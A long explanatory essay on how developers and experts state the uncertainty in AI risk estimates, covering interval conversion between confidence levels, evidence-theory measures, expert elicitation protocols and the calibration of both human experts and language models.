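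The single number does have to be the mean, because that is the right number for a decision like the one above. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that standard scoring rules reward an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of their range, although the median may be closer to what people think of as a belief. They count this among the reasons published estimates may be too high. But the difference between the mean and the median is a reason to label the figure clearly, not to lower it.

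The two assessors would value new information differently. Suppose the safeguard costs $600 million, so both would buy it, but a test could first reveal the true frequency. If it turned out to be 0.1%, the unsure assessor would skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $100 million, saving $500 million. That has a one-in-two chance, so the test is worth up to $250 million to the unsure assessor and nothing to the certain one.

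They also differ on repeated exposure to the same unknown risk. The table assumes that similar systems have the same yearly accident frequency and that accidents are otherwise independent.

| Question | Certain assessor | Unsure assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in one system next year | 1% | 1% |
| Same chance after one system has an accident in its first year | 1% | 1.81% |
| Same chance after 100 system-years without an accident | 1% | 0.35% |
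| At least one accident in 100 system-years | 63% | 47% |
| Three or more accidents in 100 system-years | 8% | 15% |

Both assessors expect an average of one accident in 100 system-years, but the unsure assessor expects accidents to cluster, because either the systems are safer than they look and probably none will fail, or they share a problem and several may. Extinction can happen only once, so clustering lowers the unsure assessor's long-run estimate of its probability, but it almost doubles the estimated probability of a run of accidents that a country can survive.

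The single-number argument is therefore correct for a one-time decision with no chance to learn more. AI regulators are rarely in that position, because a developer can usually run more tests before a release, and many companies deploy similar models that may share an unknown flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who made the same general point that two forecasts with equal probabilities can call for different policies.

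### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI apocalypse.) Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

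Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have a star, and the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden sides and would close if you saw them.

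An expert can express the same thing as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn converts them to a probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

He applies this to a group of experts whose probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 25%, and interprets that figure in three ways. The last column below uses a different conversion, which splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes.

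| Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability, Lohn's formula | Probability, ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

An expert in the top row knows everything relevant and thinks extinction is fairly unlikely. One in the middle row knows almost nothing and can't rule it out. One in the bottom row said "probability" but meant Belief. Lohn is surely right that a policymaker would want to know which of these an expert had in mind. He also shows that groups with estimates of 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it.

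However, the last two columns show a weakness in the method. When ignorance is large, the probability depends heavily on the conversion rule. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100% when there is modest evidence for an outcome and none against it.

Defenders of ordinary probability can also describe the die without new terms. It has one, two, three or four stars, so the frequency of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, and an assessor can give each of these a probability. Kaplan and Garrick call this "probability of frequency". It covers the same span as Belief and Plausibility, and also shows which values in between are more likely. Lohn replies that a distribution imposes structure that assessors can rarely justify. In this example, the assessor doesn't know how the die's maker decorates the hidden sides.

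That is a reasonable complaint, but a decision-maker still needs something to act on. If a regulator's limit is 1%, the Belief of the expert in the middle row is within the limit, but the Plausibility is about 100 times the limit. The two numbers aren't the ends of a credible interval, because they have no credibility level. Lohn warns that once an analyst combines conflicting experts, the two numbers may not even bound the probability.

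Combining experts' estimates causes further trouble. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both count the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If both count the rest as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the results depend on how the analyst treats contradictions. Dempster's rule discards them and rescales what is left, which gives 4.2% for both measures. Yager's rule counts them as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

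Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that an incident was sabotage, another is 99% sure that it was a hardware fault, and each gives the remaining 1% to a software bug. The rule makes the bug certain, because it is the only explanation that both experts consider possible. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied answers, and that experts may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice.

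He recommends only that people keep asking for a probability and add two questions: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? A developer could answer both in a paragraph beside its risk figure, much as IPCC authors add a confidence grade. It would not need to adopt any of the combination rules.

### Whether extinction probabilities belong in policy

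Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They think a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify these numbers. Car insurers can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the risk from large asteroids, but no theory of AI supports a similar estimate of extinction risk.

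That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

A good track record wouldn't show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, both common ways to grade forecasts. The same problem applies to intervals, since an expert whose 90% intervals are well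 calibrated on elections and inflation has not shown that they would be calibrated on extinction.

In a reply on the website Lawfare, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argued that governments have long regulated risks they could not calculate precisely, including pandemics and genetic modification. He recommends a *maximin* rule for possible catastrophes: choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule requires no exact probability, only a judgement that the danger is more than trivial.

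Maximin gives no reason to prefer restricting AI development over not restricting it, or the reverse, if both could lead to extinction, because they then have the same worst outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and believe that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. But as a commenter on their essay noticed, it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

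Tokson also defends the numbers themselves. He would separately estimate the chances that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that it pursues goals harmful to people, and that this leads to extinction, and then multiply them. Each step has some precedent, such as AI systems beating people at chess, AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, and humans wiping out other species. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed such precedents as too remote to help.

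Breaking the problem into steps makes an estimate easier to criticise, but it doesn't make the estimate precise. Suppose the three chances are 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming that the previous step has happened. The product is 1%. If each chance could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. That range may be enough to show that the risk deserves attention, as Tokson wants, but an assessor would have trouble defending any particular risk level.

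Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the method and evidence beside each number, not to stop publishing, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful to governments. Their argument is also much weaker for harms that have happened before. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. A developer could therefore reasonably publish an interval for losses from cyberattacks while giving only its reasoning about extinction.

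## Whether a range at one level can be converted to another

If readers could reliably convert a 50% interval to a 90% interval, it would hardly matter which level developers used, as long as they stated it. Laboratories routinely do this with a simple calculation that works for normal and lognormal distributions. But when a risk is uncertain by factors of ten, the result can change several-fold if the distribution has a different shape.

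### Multipliers for normal and lognormal distributions

If a distribution is normal, the level of a central interval determines how many standard deviations it extends on either side of the mean.

| Level of central interval | Percentiles at the ends | Standard deviations each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25th and 75th | 0.674 |
| 66% | 17th and 83rd | 0.954 |
| 90% | 5th and 95th | 1.645 |
| 95% | 2.5th and 97.5th | 1.960 |

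An interval's half-width at a new level equals its current half-width times the new level's multiplier, divided by the current level's multiplier. An estimate of 100 ± 10 at 66% becomes 100 ± 17.2 at 90%, because 10 × 1.645 ÷ 0.954 is 17.2.

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, recommends the first half of this procedure in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (1994). A laboratory that takes a 95% interval from a handbook should assume a normal distribution, unless the handbook indicates otherwise, and divide the interval's half-width by 1.960 to recover the standard deviation. But NIST warns that matching a multiplier to an exact level is difficult in practice because it requires detailed knowledge of the distributions involved.

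For a lognormal distribution, the same multipliers apply to the logarithm of the quantity. The upper end of an interval is the median times exp(zσ), where z is the multiplier and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Since σ is the same at every level, the logarithm of the span is proportional to z. A 66% interval that spans a factor of 10 therefore becomes a 90% interval that spans a factor of 10^1.72, or about 53.

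### Four developers who report "0.1% to 1% per year"

Suppose four developers each report a risk of "0.1% to 1% per year". All four ranges are central intervals, but their levels are 50%, 66%, 90% and 95%. Assume for now that all four distributions are lognormal.

The median is then halfway between the two ends on a log scale, at √(0.1 × 1) = 0.316%, a factor of 3.16 from each end. For the developer who means 66%, each end of the 90% interval is a factor of 3.16^1.72, or 7.28, from the median. The 5th percentile is therefore 0.316% ÷ 7.28 = 0.043%, and the 95th is 0.316% × 7.28 = 2.3%.

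| Level the developer means | 1.645 ÷ multiplier | Central 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end | Probability that the risk exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.019% to 5.2% | 275 | 14% |
| 66% | 1.72 | 0.043% to 2.3% | 53 | 6% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.1% to 1.0% | 10 | 0.4% |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.12% to 0.83% | 6.9 | 0.08% |

The four developers have the same median and published the same two numbers, but their 95th percentiles differ by a factor of six, and their means also differ. A risk above 2% is more than 150 times as probable for the first developer as for the last.

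The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gave its estimate of climate sensitivity at two levels, so we can use it to test this method. The likely range was 2.5 to 4°C. If that is the central 66% interval of a lognormal distribution, the 90% interval should run from 2.1 to 4.7°C, which is close to the report's very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

The lognormal conversion came close partly because the top of the likely range is only 1.6 times the bottom. The logarithm of the span grew by a factor of 1.95 between the two levels, whereas a lognormal distribution implies 1.72. Rounding could explain the difference. But if the distribution of the developer who means 66% widened as much, its 95th percentile would be 3.0% rather than 2.3%.

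### Linear rescaling

AI risk modellers already face this problem, since SaferAI's experts choose the confidence level for each range they give. These experts follow the IDEA protocol, in which they make private estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) tells experts to choose a confidence level between 50% and 100%.

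*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* has a simple formula for putting these answers on one level:

- new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C
- new upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here B is the best guess, L and U are the expert's bounds, C is the expert's confidence, and S is the level the analyst wants. For the developer whose range is a 66% interval, with the median as the best guess, the new upper end is 0.316 + 0.684 × 90/66, or 1.25%, compared with 2.3% from the lognormal calculation. The new lower end is 0.021%, about half the lognormal figure.

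The two methods give different results for two reasons. First, linear rescaling assumes that an interval's width grows in proportion to its level, so it stretches the range by 90/66, or 1.36. This would be right if half the probability were spread evenly on each side of the best guess. On a bell-shaped curve, the probability thins out away from the centre, so each extra percentage point widens the range by more than the last, and the right ratio is 1.72. Second, linear rescaling adds distance on an ordinary scale, whereas the lognormal method multiplies.

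Correcting only one of these leaves the upper end well below the 2.3% that both corrections give together. Stretching by 1.72 on the ordinary scale gives 1.50%, and stretching by 1.36 on the log scale gives 1.52%. The linear formula also assumes that probability is spread evenly, which implies that the risk cannot exceed 1.35%, a much stronger claim than the developer made.

The formula can also produce impossible numbers. If we convert the range from the developer who means a 50% interval into a 90% interval, the lower end is 0.316 − 0.216 × 90/50, or −0.07%. The implied distribution puts about 13% of its probability on negative risks. Analysts normally cut such an interval off at zero, but its upper end is still 1.55%, compared with 5.2% for the lognormal distribution.

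In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to forecast conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef and converted all their answers to 80% intervals. The conversion put some lower bounds below zero on three questions, about bleached reefs, sightings of an invasive mussel and the prevalence of a coral disease, and the team truncated those bounds.

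Linear rescaling works better for its designers' purpose, which is mainly to draw experts' answers on one graph before the discussion. The designers also ask experts to correct any converted range that doesn't match what they believe. The *Practical Guide* reports that fitting a beta or lognormal distribution instead makes little difference to the graphs. This is plausible for narrow ranges. If an expert is 80% confident that a number lies between 90 and 110, with a best guess of 100, linear rescaling to 90% gives an upper end of 111 and the lognormal method gives 113. The methods diverge when the range spans a factor of ten and the change of level is large. A reader who converts a range from a developer's published report also can't ask the assessor to correct the result.

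The formula also depends on the best guess, and IDEA does not specify whether that is a mean, a median or a mode. If the developer who means a 66% interval gave a best guess of 0.65%, close to the mean of its lognormal distribution, the converted interval would run from −0.10% to 1.13%.

This formula is simple but easy to get wrong. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* uses the same method to convert experts' ranges to 80%, but prints the ratio of the two levels upside down. Applying the printed version to the developer's 66% range would give a "90%" interval of 0.16% to 0.82%, which is narrower than the original. The researchers may well have used the correct ratio in their own calculations, but a report that gives converted ranges should still print the originals beside them so that readers can catch this kind of mistake.

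### How much depends on the shape

The lognormal distribution is a reasonable default for a risk that is the product of many uncertain factors, but a developer's true distribution could have heavier tails. Student's *t* distribution, a common heavy-tailed curve, looks like a normal curve but has more probability far from the centre. It arises when the standard deviation is itself uncertain, and NIST uses its larger multipliers to allow for this. An assessor faces a similar problem when they are unsure how much uncertainty to assign to an AI risk.

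With three degrees of freedom, as when estimating a standard deviation from four measurements, the multipliers for the 50%, 66%, 90% and 95% levels are 0.765, 1.132, 2.353 and 3.182. We apply them to the logarithm of the risk as before. For the developer who means 66%, the exponent is now 2.353 ÷ 1.132, or 2.08, and the 95th percentile rises from 2.3% to 3.5%.

The table also includes the beta distribution, which Murray and colleagues fit to every probability in their cyber models. For small probabilities like these, its upper tail is lighter than the lognormal's. Each beta distribution in the table matches the two ends of the developer's range, so its median differs slightly from 0.316%.

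| Level the developer means | 95th percentile, linear rescaling | Beta | Lognormal | Student's *t* on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.55% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| 66% | 1.25% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.96% | 0.88% | 0.83% | 0.74% |

If a developer publishes a 50% interval, a reader could estimate the 95th percentile as 1.55% or 10.9%, a sevenfold difference, depending on the method used. For a 66% interval, the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. For a 95% interval, it is only 1.3 times the lowest, because the 95th percentile lies inside the published range and the reader doesn't have to guess how far the tail extends beyond it.

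The heavy-tailed figure of 10.9% isn't an upper limit, since somebody could choose an even heavier tail. The curve behind it also puts 1.6% of the probability on risks above 100%, so an assessor would have to cap it. Treating those values as exactly 100% leaves the 95th percentile unchanged, and a tail of roughly this size is still consistent with "0.1% to 1%, 50% interval".

A reader can convert a wide interval into a narrower one much more safely than the reverse. This favours publishing the wider interval, provided that the assessor has actually judged where its ends lie. If the assessor had only a pair of quartiles and got the 95% interval by fitting a lognormal curve to them, converting it back will look reliable only because the reader makes the same lognormal assumption.

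Murray and colleagues also had to choose a distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. They used the PERT distribution, a relative of the beta with a fixed minimum and maximum. They mention lognormal and gamma distributions as alternatives for quantities such as costs, but left them out to keep the first version simple. A PERT distribution gives no probability to values above its maximum, while a lognormal distribution fitted to the same answers would give some probability to any amount of damage. The expert's bounds and stated confidence are not enough to determine which distribution is right.

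### What readers need in order to convert a range

To convert a range to another level, readers need to know both its current level and how the remaining probability is divided between the two sides. Suppose a developer's 66% interval of 0.1% to 1% comes from a lognormal distribution. If 4% of the probability lies below the interval and 30% above, the 95th percentile is 3.1%. If 30% lies below and 4% above, the 95th percentile is 0.9%, which is inside the published range. Hemming and colleagues point out that IDEA's questions do not ask experts for this split, so an analyst who treats the bounds as the ends of a central interval is assuming that the split is equal. The IPCC's "likely" is even less specific because it means *at least* 66%.

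A labelled median helps readers check the distribution's shape. If the developer reported a median of 0.5%, the upper end would be a factor of two away and the lower end a factor of five, so the range could not be a central interval from a lognormal distribution. A second interval would help more. If a central 66% interval spans a factor of 10, a central 90% interval spanning a factor of about 53 fits a lognormal distribution, while a factor of about 120 fits the heavier-tailed curve.

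The most complete solution is to publish the whole distribution. In Technical Note 1900, a later guide, NIST accepts several ways to report uncertainty, including a range with its probability, a formula for the distribution, and a large sample drawn from it. With a formula or a sample, readers can find the interval they want without converting anything. In its 1994 guidelines, NIST says laboratories that publish only a range should state its level if they know it differs significantly from what a normal distribution would imply, because some readers will assume a normal distribution.

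If an organisation has to calculate percentiles it did not ask the experts for, it can have the experts check the result. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, a European assessment of a bacterium that attacks plants, did this. The experts agreed on values for the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of each uncertain quantity. Analysts then fitted a smooth curve to those values and calculated further percentiles from it, and the experts reviewed the final distribution before accepting it. The 5th and 95th percentiles lay between values the experts had judged, so the curve could be wrong by much less there than one extended beyond a 50% interval.

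### Why a spread across experts can't be converted

All of these calculations convert a range from one level to another within a single distribution. They can't convert the spread of a panel's answers into a credible interval, because the spread doesn't contain the necessary information.

Suppose experts' median estimates of a yearly risk follow a lognormal distribution, with the middle 90% running from 0.1% to 1%. If each expert's own distribution is also lognormal and all are equally wide on the log scale, the pooled distribution's variance on that scale is the variance between the experts' medians plus the variance within each expert's distribution.

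| Span of each expert's own 90% interval | Middle 90% of the experts' medians | 90% interval of the pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None (every expert is certain) | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 1% |
| A factor of 10 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.06% to 1.6% |
| A factor of 100 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.02% to 4.2% |

A reader who knew only the medians would see the same spread in every row and could not calculate the second variance from that spread. Among Kauk's language models, the two even moved in opposite directions.

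Collecting an interval from every expert solves this problem, but the method of combining them still matters. Suppose one expert's central 90% interval is 0.01% to 0.1% and another's is 1% to 10%. IDEA analysts often average the lower ends and the upper ends separately, which here gives about 0.5% to 5%. Labeling the result "90%" because both inputs were 90% intervals can be misleading. If both experts' distributions are lognormal and the analyst weights them equally, the averaged interval contains only 37% of the pooled probability and excludes the first expert's entire interval. The central 90% interval of the pooled distribution runs from 0.013% to 7.8%.

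Jiang and colleagues say the evidence on averaging is mixed. They accept averaging as a reasonable option because it is simple, but say that pooling the fitted distributions may perform better. Murray and colleagues pool distributions, so they need a range and a confidence level from each expert.

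## Which levels experts can estimate and readers can understand

An interval is safest to use at the level the expert was asked for, because converting it to another level means guessing the shape of the distribution. It therefore matters which levels people can judge well. Psychologists usually test this by asking people for ranges for known quantities, such as the population of Spain, and counting how often the ranges contain the true value.

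### Ranges that barely respond to the level

The best-known experiments appear in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), which first circulated as a draft in 1969. Alpert and Raiffa asked students, mostly at Harvard Business School, for percentiles of unknown quantities. In the first experiment, they asked everyone for a median and a central 50% interval, but asked different subgroups for different outer pairs of values.

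| Outer values requested | Share of true values that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Lowest and highest possible | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | Undefined | 38% |

Each row is based on at least 500 answers. Students who gave 99.8% intervals included the true value 60% of the time, only slightly more often than the 54% for students who gave 98% intervals.

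Alpert and Raiffa then asked two more groups for the 1st and 99th percentiles, showed them how badly they had done, urged them to spread out their extreme values, and tested them again. The share of true values inside the 50% intervals rose from 33% to 44%, and inside the 98% intervals from 61% to 77%. If the errors were normally distributed, the 50% intervals would at first have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain the intended share, and the 98% intervals about 2.7 times as wide. After training, the 50% intervals were nearly wide enough, with a factor of about 1.2, but the 98% intervals still had to be about 1.9 times as wide.

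In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked people how confident they were in their own ranges. Some who gave a 90% interval put its chance of being right at 50% or less, and the true hit rate was even lower. Across five experiments, people gave ranges of about the same width whether the instructions asked for high or low confidence, in numbers or in words. Overconfidence was therefore large for 90% intervals and smaller for 50% intervals.

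That is only weak support for the 50% level. If people give the same range whatever the level, the lower label will fit better by luck, even though nobody has estimated a quartile. This is rather alarming for a risk figure. If an expert would write "0.1% to 1%" under any instruction, a regulator would read a 5% probability that the risk is above 1% if the questionnaire asked for a 90% interval, but a 25% probability if it asked for a 50% interval.

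Some evidence also supports a level close to the IPCC's. In *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, Budescu and Du (2007) had people forecast a random sample of stocks with 50%, 70% and 90% intervals. The 90% intervals were too narrow, the 50% intervals were too wide, and the 70% intervals were about right. We would expect this pattern from people who vary their ranges too little between levels, since their intervals must change from too wide to too narrow at some level. But that level depends on how difficult the questions are. Alpert and Raiffa's students gave ranges that were already too narrow at 50%, so a 70% interval from them would presumably have been too narrow as well.

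McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that experts were about as overconfident as novices. They asked students at the University of California, San Diego, and information technology professionals about both the university and the IT industry, so each group knew one subject better. On the subject they knew better, people centred their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

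Weather forecasters are an exception. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler in the 1970s, forecasters gave central 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature, and these contained the true value 73% and 79% of the time. Forecasters make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year and find out the next day whether they were right, while people who estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic get no such feedback.

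### Changing the question

Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that the size of the error depended greatly on how the researcher asked. One remedy they tested was to ask for each end of the range separately. The person first gives a number that has a 90% chance of being below the truth, then one that has a 90% chance of being above it. These numbers are the ends of a central 80% interval, but people answer differently than when asked for a range. In a comparison that Mandelkern and a co-author cite, 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a range and 57% of the time when they gave two separate values.

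Mandelkern and a co-author use such gaps to argue that psychologists overstate how overconfident people are. Some of the error seems to come from the task, but 57% is still far below 80%. Asking two separate questions also fixes how much probability lies above the upper end, which asking for "a 90% range" leaves open.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which SaferAI used, experts give two bounds and a best guess, then choose the confidence level for their interval. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested this four-step question in three studies. In two of them, 21 and 24 health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time.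 Two of the studies also tested the usual three-point question, which assigns a level in advance, and the four-step question did better by a moderate margin (a standardised difference of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18).

A shortfall of 12 points is much smaller than earlier experiments found, although the samples are small and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. It is less clear what improved. An expert who labels a range "60%" instead of accepting a printed "90%" gives a more honest label but does not say where the 95th percentile lies, so the analyst still has to rescale the range to estimate it.

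Experts can instead assign probabilities to ranges of values, from which an analyst calculates the interval. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each. The resulting intervals were better calibrated than ordinary 90% intervals, and people who had practised with bins considered more values when they later gave ordinary intervals. For an AI risk, the bins could be powers of ten, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1% per year. An expert then has to assign a probability to "above 10%", even if it is zero, and the analyst can calculate an interval at any level by interpolating within a bin.

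The statistician Andrew Gelman suggests correcting the answer instead. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), he recommends writing down a reasonable range without worrying about its level, then assuming it has only a 33% chance of containing the true value, as in Alpert and Raiffa's results. Widening the range by a factor of 1.5 gives a 50% interval, and tripling the width of that interval gives a 95% interval. For positive quantities, he does this on the log scale. For example, an initial range of 0.1% to 1% per year becomes a 50% interval of 0.06% to 1.8% and a 95% interval of 0.002% to 56%.

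The second interval is so wide that few regulators could use it, though it may fairly reflect the uncertainty in a quick guess. However, the rule assumes that the assessor is as overconfident as the average student in 1969, and Gelman notes that people who have read about overconfidence may already have widened their ranges.

### Scoring experts with Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that keeps the 90% level and tests how well calibrated each expert is at that level. Experts answer the questions of interest and perhaps ten or twenty "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. For every question they give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins, and for a well-calibrated expert the true values should fall in the bins, from lowest to highest, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of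 the time.

The analyst compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p by computing 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of seed questions. If the expert is well calibrated, this quantity roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's accuracy score is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one. With 20 seed questions, the score falls quickly as misses accumulate:

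| True values in the four bins | Share inside the 90% intervals | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 60% | 0.006 |

The analyst multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow distributions, and weights each expert's answers by the product. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy scores can vary by factors of a hundred or more, while narrowness scores usually vary much less, so an expert cannot make up for many misses by giving narrow distributions.

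The method's record confirms the overconfidence found in laboratories. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications in 2018 and reported that 227 of the 320 experts had an accuracy score below 0.05. Anyone who publishes a 90% interval from a single expert therefore risks publishing one that is too narrow. But the other 93 experts passed a test at this level, and an analyst can use the method to find them. Bamber and colleagues used it for their estimates of ice-sheet collapse.

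For AI, it is hard to find seed questions that resemble the real one. An analyst could ask cybersecurity experts about last year's ransomware payments before the figures came out. A good score would be a reason to trust an expert's range for next year's payments, but a much weaker reason to trust the same expert's range for the chance of losing control of a model.

### Language models as estimators

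Language models now supply many of the published figures, so their calibration matters too. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals around population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The 400 questions covered health, personality and jobs. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

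The wording may have contributed to these results. One of the sample questions asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as the tiny sampling error of a large survey instead of its own uncertainty about the answer. Developers have also released stronger models since, and each company's larger model did better. But the best hit rate was only 44%, so models would have to improve a lot to match the stated confidence level.

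Hobor and colleagues found that more reasoning made the intervals wider without making them significantly more likely to contain the truth. Kauk found that maximum reasoning raised the upper end of models' intervals for existential risk. Hobor and colleagues' results give readers little reason to take that higher figure as a sign of more careful thought about the tail.

Like people, models also tend to give the same range whatever level is requested. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions that need only an order-of-magnitude answer, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Intervals from GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, contained the answer 63% of the time when the requested level was 90%, 59% when it was 95%, and 64% when it was 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of the distribution its knowledge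 would support. If that part holds about 65% of the probability, coverage will stay near 65% however high the requested level.

Results differ when the range is fixed and the model only has to estimate the probability that the answer falls within it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were 88% confident on average in their chosen answers and right 79% of the time. When answers only had to be correct to within 20 years, the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence but being right 92% of the time. Models, like people, seem to be better at judging a given range than at producing one.

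Statistical correction works well when there are resolved questions to learn from. Hobor and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues both used *conformal prediction*, which measures how badly a model's ranges miss on one set of questions, then widens its ranges on new questions enough to reach the intended level. It brought coverage close to the target in both studies. Its coverage guarantee holds only if the new questions are like the old ones, and no set of resolved questions is much like "What is the yearly chance that AI causes a catastrophe?"

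The problem arose in SaferAI's cyber risk models, where the simulated experts' narrow ranges helped to lower some estimates of expected loss. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially when the question was about more capable AI. The human experts' estimates of AI's effect varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so this gap in uncertainty was widest where the human experts disagreed most.

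### How many answers it takes to check a level

Gelman's *Why I prefer 50% rather than 95% intervals* (2016) gives three reasons for choosing the narrower interval. The ends of a 50% interval are more stable in computer simulations. Anyone can check 50% intervals, since about half of them should contain the true value. They also show where a quantity will probably lie, without aiming at what he calls "an unrealistic near-certainty". His colleague Bob Carpenter added that he had stopped validating models with 95% intervals because he never knew what to conclude if 4 cases out of 30 fell outside. His uncertainty was reasonable, since well-calibrated 95% intervals would miss 4 or more cases out of 30 about 6% of the time.

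However, 90% intervals are better than 50% intervals for catching overconfidence. Suppose an assessor makes every range 63% as wide as it should be. If the errors are normally distributed, their 90% intervals will contain the truth 70% of the time and their 50% intervals 33% of the time. An examiner wants at most a 5% chance of failing an honest assessor and at least an 80% chance of catching this overconfident one. The second row of the table covers ranges that are too wide by the same factor.

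| Assessor's fault | 90% intervals: real coverage | Questions needed | 50% intervals: real coverage | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges too narrow | 70% | 25 | 33% | 53 |
| Ranges too wide | 99% | 46 | 72% | 35 |

With 90% intervals, the examiner fails anyone who misses six or more questions out of 25. An honest assessor has a 3% chance of failing, and the overconfident one has an 81% chance. The difference is easy to detect because the overconfident assessor misses 30% of questions instead of 10%. At the 50% level, the same fault raises the miss rate only from 50% to 67%, which takes many more questions to distinguish from bad luck. Even if real coverage were as low as 30%, the same 20-point shortfall as in the 90% case, the examiner would need 37 questions rather than 25.

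Since most studies find that people's intervals are too narrow, this calculation favours asking for 90% intervals when someone plans to score the intervals. Gelman's argument is better suited to readers who will judge them by eye.

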